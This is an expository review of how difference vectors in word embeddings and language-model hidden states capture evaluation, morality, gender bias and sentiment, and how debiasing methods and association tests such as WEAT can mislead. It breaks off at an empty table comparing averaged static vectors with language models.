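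Because the scales overlap, an axis can agree with ratings of kindness without measuring kindness. Suppose people's ratings of kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8, and an axis that captures only goodness correlates at 0.6 with the goodness ratings. If the axis's errors are unrelated to kindness, its correlation with the kindness ratings will be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. So an axis that contains nothing specific to kindness would still land around the middle of the range that Kozlowski and colleagues found.

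### Making winter kinder

Overlap also matters when a program moves a word along an axis. Kozlowski and colleagues, for example, moved *winter* towards *beautiful* on the axis from *ugly* to *beautiful*, and the model became more likely to describe winter as kind.

Suppose, for example, that the vector for *winter* has length 1 and is at right angles to both the beauty axis and the kindness axis, and that the cosine between the two axes is 0.3.

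1. Kozlowski and colleagues added a vector 0.35 times as long as the word's own. This moves *winter* from 0 to 0.35 on the beauty axis.
2. A step along one axis moves a word along another by the length of the step times the cosine between them. *Winter* therefore also moves from 0 to 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 on the kindness axis.
3. They then shrank the new vector back to its original length. This reduces the two positions to about 0.33 and 0.10, but their ratio is still 0.3.

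The change in position would happen in any space with overlapping axes. The experiment tested whether the models' answers would change too. Kozlowski and colleagues asked each model whether it associated a word more with *kind* or with *cruel*, and compared the two answers' probabilities before and after the move. They averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the choices, and did the same for the other axes.

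Moving a word along one axis had side effects on answers about other axes, and these grew in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, the side effects were about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern. Other researchers had noticed these effects but had mostly treated them as random. These results suggest that measuring the angles between axes first can predict many of them.

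### What is lost when the overlap goes

Removing the overlap might prevent these side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whitening, a transformation that Park, Choe and Veitch had used to separate concepts in language models. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction, so attributes that varied together across the vocabulary overlap less.

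Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap is part of what the words mean to people. If people tend to think of beautiful things as kind, removing that association from an axis will make it match their ratings less closely.

Whitening could also lower agreement with people by amplifying noise. It enlarges the many directions in which words hardly differ until they count as much as the others. If those directions contain mostly noise, agreement would fall even if the overlap between the axes meant nothing. The close match between the angles of the axes and the human ratings is therefore better evidence that the overlap is meaningful.

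### Good deeds in bad grammar

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, reach a less favourable conclusion about overlap. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. This gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. Two separate groups of people rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one for morality and the other for grammar. These are some of the average ratings:

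| Sentence | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 9.05 | 8.88 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | 8.66 | −7.00 |
| I stole medication from an elderly patient in my care. | −8.59 | 8.52 |
| I steals many medications from elderly patients under me cares last weeks secretly. | −8.42 | −5.61 |

When people rated sentences for morality and grammar, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.05. When Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, rated the same sentences, the correlation was 0.46. For a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, the model's grammar rating was −3.77, while people's was 8.22.

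Cho and colleagues made a second set of 68 sentences by adding objects of different prices to the same 17 actions. In one, the narrator notices a cheap Casio watch on a nurse's wrist while donating a kidney, and in another the watch is an expensive Omega. The models had to judge the value of the object. The table compares the models' grammar ratings with people's ratings of morality and grammar, and their price ratings with their own moral ratings and the objects' actual prices (on a logarithmic scale):

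| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
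| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Some models kept the kinds of value apart about as well as people did, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models such as GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5. The number of parameters didn't predict which models mixed them up, since Qwen2.5 72B did and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B didn't. Models from the same family tended to give similar results, which suggests that training matters more than size.

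The evidence about price is weaker than the evidence about grammar because nobody asked people to judge the objects. The actual prices show the models were wrong, but people might also value a watch less after reading about it in a crime story.

### Why the effect goes one way

Morality affected the ratings of grammar and price, but not the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with their grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasize moral judgment more.

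An overlap between the two directions could cause this asymmetry, even though the cosine between them is the same both ways, if the sentences differ much more along one direction than along the other. Suppose the directions for morality and grammar have a cosine of 0.3, and the sentences vary by 5 units in morality and 1 unit in grammar. Their positions on the grammar axis will then vary by 1 unit because of grammar and by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units because of morality. Their positions on the moral axis will vary by 5 units because of morality and by only 0.3 units because of grammar.

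Cho and colleagues looked for moral, grammar and price directions in the internal states of several open models. To find the moral direction, they took the average state for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average for 48 about bad ones. They found the grammar and price directions in a similar way. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of 68 sentences on the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. A sentence's moral content affected its position on the grammar direction, but grammatical errors did not significantly affect its position on the moral direction.

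Within the same model, the correlation between the moral and price positions went from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 in a middle one. So the overlap between two kinds of value depends on which layer one measures.

### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether the moral direction causes the errors, Cho and colleagues changed the models' internal states while the models were rating sentences. Removing the part of each state that lay along the moral direction didn't reliably affect the moral ratings, so the researchers reversed that part instead, as Ishibashi and colleagues' mirror did with word embeddings. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the agreement between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It didn't change the model's ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

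When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in three models, the models' other judgments improved. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings agreed more with people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also improved. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments.

It is odd that reversing the moral direction helps, but this could happen if the direction captures only half of the moral information that affects a model's grammar rating. Suppose the rating is g + 0.5m, where g is the quality of the grammar and m is the morality of the action. Reversing half of the moral term gives g + 0.25m − 0.25m = g, which removes the interference. Reversing the whole term would give g − 0.5m, and the ratings would be just as inaccurate, but biased towards crimes instead of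 good deeds. Cho and colleagues also suggest that a model may represent morality in more than one way, although they say they don't know why removal was less effective.

### Is it really morality?

Moral sentences differ from immoral ones in other ways, so Cho and colleagues tested several alternative explanations:

- Rare wording doesn't explain the effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between ratings of morality and grammar was still 0.40 when they used sentences whose wording was about equally predictable at every level of grammar.
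- Famous brands don't explain the overlap with price. It remained when they rebuilt the price direction with generic descriptions, such as "famous painting" in place of "Banksy painting".
- Later training doesn't fully explain it either. Moral positions were also related to grammar and price positions in versions of the models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so learning to predict text was enough to produce some overlap.
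- The instructions do make a difference. Of the 11 models that mixed up morality and grammar, six still did so when the prompt defined the terms, ten when it gave examples, and none when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. For price, reasoning reduced the number from 19 models to 4.

The remaining alternative is valence, or pleasantness, which matters most for a good–bad axis. If a model represented goodness as a single quantity, pleasant scenes should raise its grammar ratings as much as moral ones do. Cho and colleagues tested this with morally neutral sentences, such as ones about sinking into a hot bath or finding a decomposing rat. Across the 11 models, the average correlation with grammar ratings was 0.18 for valence and 0.37 for morality. So the interference with grammar comes mostly from something more specific than pleasantness.

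In Qwen2.5 7B, price ratings correlated more strongly with valence (0.85) than with morality (0.73). To separate the two, Cho and colleagues wrote new sentences in which bad things happened to people who behaved well, and good things to people who behaved badly. In these sentences, the correlation between the model's moral and price ratings was 0.45, and adjusting for valence didn't reduce it. The separation was only partial, however, because morality and valence still had a correlation of 0.67 when another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the sentences.

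Cho and colleagues also tested axes built from words and phrases, using embedding models from OpenAI and Google that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Their grammar axis ran from phrases such as "poorly written" to phrases such as "well written". In OpenAI's model, the sentences' positions on this axis correlated much more strongly with people's moral ratings (0.68) than with their grammar ratings (0.14).

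The likely reason is that a sentence about donating a kidney isn't about grammar, however many mistakes it contains. The axis can't place the sentence by topic, so it can use only the general approval that "well written" shares with other words of praise. Something similar may have happened when Osgood's students had to decide whether a fraud was fragrant or foul.

### Faithful or confused?

Kozlowski and colleagues treat the overlap between axes for different good qualities as accurately reflecting human meaning, while Cho and colleagues treat it as a confusion that people don't share. Both can be right, because they tested different things. People's ratings of different good qualities tend to rise and fall together across ordinary words, and the models' axes reproduce that pattern. But people can also tell two qualities apart when they conflict, and some models can't do this reliably.

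A little algebra shows why the first kind of test can miss the confusion. Suppose an axis should measure quality A but actually measures A + 0.5B, and that both qualities have the same spread. If the correlation between A and B is ρ, the axis's correlation with A is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

In a vocabulary where the correlation ρ between A and B is 0.8, the axis has a correlation of 0.98 with A, so it looks almost perfect. In a balanced set of sentences where ρ is 0, the same axis has a correlation of 0.89 with A and 0.45 with B. The correlation with B would be zero if the axis measured only A, so the second test shows that it measures both, which the first test does not show.

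The studies also looked at different kinds of value. The evidence that overlap reflects human judgment comes from scales such as kindness, health and beauty, which people's own ratings also link. The evidence of confusion is clearest for grammar, which people easily separate from morality, perhaps because grammar is a quality of the sentence and morality is a quality of the action. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether people keep morality apart from beauty or pleasantness, which Osgood's results suggest would be harder.

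A match with human ratings also doesn't show that moving a word along one axis changes its position on others the way people's judgments would change. Someone who comes to find winter more beautiful may not also find it kinder, even if people rate beautiful things as kind on average. Kozlowski and colleagues measured this change in the models but not in people.

For words of praise and blame, a high correlation with valence ratings is weak evidence that an axis measures blame. *Cruel*, *dishonest* and *greedy* are both blameworthy and unpleasant, so an axis for either quality would put them at the bad end. Words like *toothache*, which is unpleasant but blameless, would distinguish the two axes. But if such words make up only a small part of a vocabulary, the axis could misplace nearly all of them and still have a high correlation overall.

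## What does the man-to-woman vector reveal about bias?

The offset from *man* to *woman* should be easier to interpret than *good* minus *bad*, because we can check in a dictionary whether *brother* or *waitress* is male or female. Researchers have used this offset to argue that embeddings pick up sexism from their training text. There is good evidence for this, but the best of it comes from sources other than the analogies that made the argument famous.

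### Building a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They started with ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*. The offsets of these pairs aren't parallel, partly because some of the words have other senses, as in "man the station", so they used principal component analysis to find the direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in the offsets. The calculation squares each offset's component along g, so swapping the words in a pair doesn't change g, though it would change an average offset.

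They also placed occupations on the axis from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male end. Crowdworkers judged how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the axis. Most occupations lean only slightly either way. The average absolute cosine with g across 327 occupations was 0.08, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions.

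To find analogies, 3CosAdd needs three words from the user. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted the program to choose both words of the second pair, so they scored every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

score(x, y) = cos(*she* − *he*, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 means a cosine of 0.5. Without this limit, the best female partner for most words would be *her*, because *her* is so feminine. Closeness only determines which pairs are eligible, so it can't make up for a poor direction as it can in 3CosAdd. A high score is therefore better evidence that two words differ in the way *she* and *he* do.

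Ten crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as *queen* and *king*, and stereotyped in 29, such as *nurse* and *surgeon* or *sewing* and *carpentry*. The stereotyped pairs show that the embedding contains stereotypes, but not how common they are, because the search selected the top pairs from about 350 million possible ones.

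### Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor

The analogy in the paper's title came from 3CosAdd, which can't return any of the words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that this makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" an impossible answer. The pair search can't return it either, because the offset from *doctor* to *doctor* is zero and has no direction. They ran the best-known examples again on the same Google News vectors:

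| Question | 3CosAdd | 3CosAdd, input words allowed | Pair search, original settings | Pair search, fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* : *doctor*, *woman* : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* | *midwife* | *gynecologist* |
| *he* : *doctor*, *she* : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* | *nurse* | *nurse* |
| *man* : *computer programmer*, *woman* : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* | no answer | *schoolteacher* |

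The pair search returned no result for the last question because Bolukbasi and colleagues had kept only the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, which didn't include *computer programmer*.

Nissim and colleagues conclude that it isn't fair to call an embedding biased for not giving an answer that the program excludes. But the answers in the third column don't show that the embedding is unbiased. With the same setting, 3CosAdd also answers "man is to king as woman is to what?" with *king* instead of *queen*, so its answer about doctors doesn't rule out bias.

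*Gynecologist* raises a different problem, because it may reflect who the patients are rather than who does the job. The ten best answers to the *man* and *woman* version also include *obstetrician* and *midwife*, and all three occupations have women as patients. When *dog* replaces *woman* and input words are allowed as answers, the answer is *veterinarian*.

The results of the pair search also depend on its settings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or fewer, moderate changes to the distance limit gave *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife* or *woman* as the partner for *doctor*. With 100,000 words, the partner was *gynecologist* at every limit from 0.8 to 1.2.

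Researchers also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed their questions. They reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*, but the search had returned *police* as the counterpart for *black*. For one analogy in the third version, Nissim and colleagues found that the reported answer ranked about 7,000th on average. A striking analogy is very weak evidence of bias if people can find the bias they expect even after asking the opposite question.

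### Measuring pleasantness directly

A better test compares whole lists of words and doesn't search for an answer. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted one from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and most are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. The embedding version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with cosines. The score of a word w is

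s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the pleasant words) − (mean cosine of w with the unpleasant words)

If all the vectors have length 1, this is the dot product of w with a good–bad axis built from the same seed words. WEAT then takes two lists of target words, such as flowers and insects, and divides the difference between their mean scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. This effect size can't exceed 2. These are some of the results with GloVe vectors, next to those of the original psychological studies:

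| Target words | Compared with | GloVe | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male and female names | Career and family words | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Science and arts words | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The human and GloVe results point in the same direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because the human figures depend on how much reaction times vary and the GloVe figures depend on how much words vary.

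The result for names directly measures evaluation. In practice, a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the valence of their words would give a review a lower score if it mentioned an African American name. But the unpleasant words include *poverty* and *jail*, so the lower score could come from sympathetic writing about hardship as well as from hostile writing.

Gender differs from race here. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found no clear difference between male and female names in their association with positive and negative emotion words. An embedding can therefore link women with family and the arts without placing them lower on a good–bad axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that such links may still do harm, because a flattering association with *attractive* could weaken the association with *professional*.

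Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found that, across 50 occupations, the association of an occupation's name with female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who are women. So part of what people call bias in an embedding is accurate information about an unequal labour market.

### How a neutral word can look biased

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) systematically overestimates bias. One reason is that cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, and a vector's length depends on how frequent the word is. Suppose a word of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with both *pleasant* and *unpleasant*. If the vectors for *pleasant* and *unpleasant* have lengths 2 and 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the word appears slightly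 closer to *pleasant*. Comparing two lists of target words removes this error only if both lists are about equally close to the attribute words, such as *pleasant* and *unpleasant*.

The other reason is that the effect size can be large even when the actual difference is tiny. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that *door* is significantly more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but significantly more female when they are *man* and *woman*. They contrived these examples, and the standard tests use at least six words in each list, which makes such reversals less likely.

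Their alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1. It doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector. If the direction comes from one pair, such as *man* and *woman*, and word2vec's factorisation is exact, then

RIPA(w) = constant × log [ P(w | *man*) / P(w | *woman*) ]

The right side depends only on how often words occur together in the corpus, so one can calculate how gendered a word should be and compare this with how gendered it is in the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for Wikipedia, averaging over ten gender pairs, with vectors from skip-gram, the word2vec variant that learns to tell real neighbours from random words. These are the average sizes of the association, ignoring its direction:

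| Words | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as *queen* | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as *nurse* | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words, such as *calf* | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, skip-gram didn't make neutral words more gendered than they were in the corpus, but it amplified the gender associations of stereotyped words. A likely cause is that a word like *nurse* shares contexts with many other female-associated words, which pulls its vector towards theirs even where the text doesn't mention gender.

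The corpus figures depend on an estimated constant. A different estimate would rescale the figures for all three groups by roughly the same factor, so the contrast between neutral and stereotyped words would remain. The choice of words is a bigger concern, because the stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another embedding. The list therefore favours words that look gendered in embeddings, and some of the apparent amplification may come from that selection.

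An embedding can make a word's gender association more female or more male than it is in the corpus. On a scale where negative numbers indicate female associations, *nurse* went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the embedding, while *doctor* went from −0.135 to −0.059. *Architect* went from slightly female, at −0.063, to male, at 0.162. Someone who saw only the embedding would wrongly conclude that Wikipedia associates architects with men. A single word's position on the gender axis is therefore poor evidence of how a corpus treats that word.

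Simple counts can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers don't mention what readers already assume. Establishing how a corpus treats nurses or architects requires reading the passages where the words occur.

### What remains after removing the direction

If bias were just a word's position along g, removing it would be easy. Bolukbasi and colleagues do this in two steps. For every word that isn't gendered by definition, they subtract the part of its vector that lies along g and restore the length to 1:

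new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

They then adjust pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that the two words differ only along g. This makes *babysit* equally close to both.

After the subtraction, the pair search found *physician* instead of *nurse* as the female counterpart of *doctor*, and the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy hardly changed. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues checked analogies above a certain strength, they found that the method preserved 80.0% of the biased ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. They attribute this to the list of words exempt from the subtraction, which a classifier had extended and which included *wolf cub* but not *godfather*. When they chose the words their own way, the same subtraction preserved 36.7% of the biased analogies and 94.9% of the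 appropriate ones.

Even with a perfect list, debiasing would leave words largely grouped by their original bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% with the debiased vectors and 98.3% with the originals.

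So much remains because the gender direction can contribute very little to the similarity between two words. If the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* is 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with g, the gender direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. After the subtraction, their cosine is (0.5 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 0.48. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and to other jobs that people associate with women.

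Some of the remaining information may reflect topic rather than stereotype. The most male-biased words include *rookie* and *training camp*, and the most female-biased include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, so a program that separated sport from clothing and childcare would also do well at telling the two groups apart. The remaining information can still be harmful. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program trained on past hiring decisions could learn from such words to prefer men, without ever using *he* or *she*.

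Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the subtraction can work perfectly in a narrower sense. If the factorisation is exact, removing every direction spanned by the chosen pairs' offsets is equivalent to training on a corpus in which the two words of each pair are interchangeable. This guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so removing *man* minus *woman* doesn't ensure the same result for *policeman* and *policewoman*, whose offset may point in a different direction.

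### Do the axes match what people think?

For sociologists, the associations are often the object of study and not a fault to correct. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built axes for gender, race and class by averaging the offsets of several word pairs, such as *rich* minus *poor* for class. They then asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items on scales from 0 to 100, with questions such as how masculine a steak is. The items included foods, sports, jobs and first names. These are the correlations between the ratings and the positions on two of the axes:

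| Vectors | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. The researchers had picked items they expected to differ widely, which tends to raise correlations. The axes also worked best where people saw a clear difference. On race, the Google News axis put every pair of first names that people clearly distinguished in the same order as the ratings, but it did little better than chance for clothing (51.8%).

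An association can match survey responses and still be false. African American musicians in Detroit created techno in the 1980s, but both the embedding and the survey respondents placed it towards the white end of the race axis. The axis reflected what people now associate with techno rather than its history. For occupations, gender associations happen to match the actual share of women closely.

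The evidence best supports using an axis built from several word pairs, applied to many words, to show which associations are common in a corpus and how they differ between corpora. Kozlowski and colleagues used this method to trace associations with gender and class through twentieth-century American books, whose authors no one can survey now. They also propose training embeddings repeatedly on different samples of the texts to check whether an association depends on only a few texts.

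Recent work suggests that such checks should include the geometry of the embedding. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard association tests on seven models before and after whitening the vectors. Whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of the 70 cases. With word2vec, the link between gender and career or family barely changed (1.89 before, 1.81 after), but the links between gender and maths, science or the arts were no longer significant.

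Whitening doesn't necessarily make word vectors more accurate. It clearly helped GPT-2, an early language model whose vectors nearly all point the same way. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors placed weapons closer to pleasant words than they placed musical instruments. For word2vec, whitening improved agreement with human similarity ratings on one benchmark and reduced it on two others, so neither version is clearly more accurate. Of the career and science results, only the career result holds both with and without whitening.

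### From association to behaviour

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, these names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Comparing the two results assumes that pleasantness can stand in for getting an interview, which later evidence makes doubtful for AI systems.

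*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether stereotypes about Chilean surnames predict biased decisions in eight language models. The models first estimated the social status of people with each surname, then scored applicants whose records were identical apart from the name. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames as 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common surnames, but its scores for applicants hardly differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, though this estimate is very imprecise with so few models. The study measured associations using prompts, not vectors, but it shows that a model can have a strong stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions in a given task.

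Abdullah X also cites a larger comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), which covered hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between bias measured inside a model and bias in its applications. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares association scores in models of images and text with performance on a standard benchmark. This doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because benchmark performance doesn't measure whether a model treats groups differently.

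Careful researchers therefore use association tests as supporting evidence. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested chat models directly for recruitment bias, then ran WEAT on two separate embedding models. The embeddings contained matching stereotypes, but the paper describes this as indirect evidence that doesn't establish a cause. The direct way to find out whether a hiring system discriminates is still Bertrand and Mullainathan's method of submitting the same application under different names and comparing the decisions.

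## Do difference vectors inside language models have the same weaknesses?

In a static embedding, *bad* has the same vector in "bad weather" and "not too bad". A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or word piece, but dozens of layers then add to that vector, using information from the preceding words. So the resulting vector, called a hidden state, depends on both the sentence and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses "not too bad" as an example of how a static vector can mislead, along with *idiot* when a friend says it as a joke.

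Hidden states can separate uses of a word that a static vector averages together. But subtracting one hidden state from another brings back most of the weaknesses of word offsets, partly because hidden states contain a lot of information besides meaning.

### Spelling gets in the way

To predict the next word, a model needs more information about *boat* than that it is a vehicle that floats. Feucht and colleagues point out that *boat* is also a singular, lower-case noun that starts with *b* and rhymes with *coat*. The difference between two hidden states includes differences of all these kinds.

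Feucht and colleagues tested parallelograms in Llama-2-7b by putting each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and reading the hidden state at the end of the word. They then computed *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* and checked whether the nearest word was *Beijing*. With unaltered hidden states, accuracy was 47%.

To remove the irrelevant information, they used the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact spelling. Multiplying every hidden state by the combined weights of 80 meaning-copying heads raised accuracy to 80%. The spelling-copying heads worked better for analogies such as "*code* is to *coding* as *dance* is to *dancing*".

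This may help because, for offsets of equal length, the target ranks above the start word only if the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. Suppose the shared relation makes up 30% of each offset's squared length, and the other 70% is spelling and other details that differ from pair to pair. The cosine is then only 0.3. If a filter cuts the unrelated details from 70% to 20% of the original squared length and leaves the shared 30% intact, the cosine rises to 30/50, or 0.6.

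The search covered only the words in the same task, not the whole vocabulary, which made it easier than usual. Even so, when the arithmetic failed on simple grammatical tasks, the nearest word was often one of the words in the question, as with static embeddings.

Opposites have no single offset, so they may need a more flexible operation. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with several examples of antonyms. Along some directions in the hidden states, a fitted equation predicted the position of the answer from the positions of the question word and the punctuation after it. The equation can reverse the question word's position, because it multiplies that position by a fitted number that can be negative, so this result is not evidence for a fixed offset.

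### From word pairs to sets of sentences

Most work on hidden states doesn't use word pairs at all. It uses a *difference-of-means vector*:

v = (mean hidden state of one set of texts) − (mean hidden state of a contrasting set)

This is the ordinary offset when each set contains one word, and the average offset when the sets come from a list of word pairs. The sets can also contain whole sentences, so researchers can build a direction for something that no pair of words expresses. Cho and colleagues built their moral direction this way. As with word lists, the vector also includes any other consistent difference between the two sets.

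Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction in a model's hidden states mostly captured whether a text was positive or negative. When they removed this direction while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored a summary of the preceding words there, which a static embedding can't do.

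A single direction can be real and still account for little of any one difference vector. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write a good and a bad version of each of 221 everyday events, in four tones and for four audiences. They then subtracted each bad version's hidden state from that of the matching good version, in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

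The average difference for new events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the average for the training events. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference.

Averaging explains most of the gap between these figures. Suppose 20% of each difference's squared length lies along a shared direction and the other 80% is unrelated from one difference to the next. Two single differences would then have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. In an average of 132 differences (33 test events in four tones), the unrelated part shrinks to 0.8/132, or about 0.006, so the average's cosine with the shared direction is √(0.2/0.206), or about 0.985.

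By this estimate, the good-minus-bad differences are about as parallel as grammatical offsets in word2vec, and far more parallel than offsets for synonyms and antonyms. Some of the remaining variation is systematic and depends, for example, on whether the text is formal or casual.

However, the pairs do not isolate an evaluative shift, because the facts change along with the evaluation. In one pair, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and either tells its guests clearly or tells them badly and keeps them waiting.

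### Reading valence from single words

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used difference-of-means vectors to build one axis for valence and another for arousal. For each of 27 emotions, they took the mean hidden state of Reddit comments that people had labelled with that emotion and subtracted the mean for neutral comments. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and looked for the directions in which the vectors best matched those ratings.

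In Llama 3.1 8B, the positions of 44,728 English words on the valence axis correlated at 0.71 with human ratings, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.23. The valence result is impressive for an axis derived from 27 emotions, but it is slightly below the 0.73 that Plisiecki obtained by fitting a GloVe axis directly to human ratings. A language model may have little advantage when it is given one word at a time, because it has no context to use.

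### How much do averaged word vectors already contain?

Several studies in 2026 reported directions for more specific states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. To get the pain direction, they took the difference between the models' mean activations on the two sets and removed the main directions in which activations on the control sentences varied.

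Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this needs a language model. The test replaced each sentence's hidden state with the plain average of its words' static vectors, which ignores word order, and repeated the analysis with GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), this time comparing the scores of pain sentences with those of controls. All the AUCs below come from sentences that the researchers had not used to build the direction:

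| Test | Averaged static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
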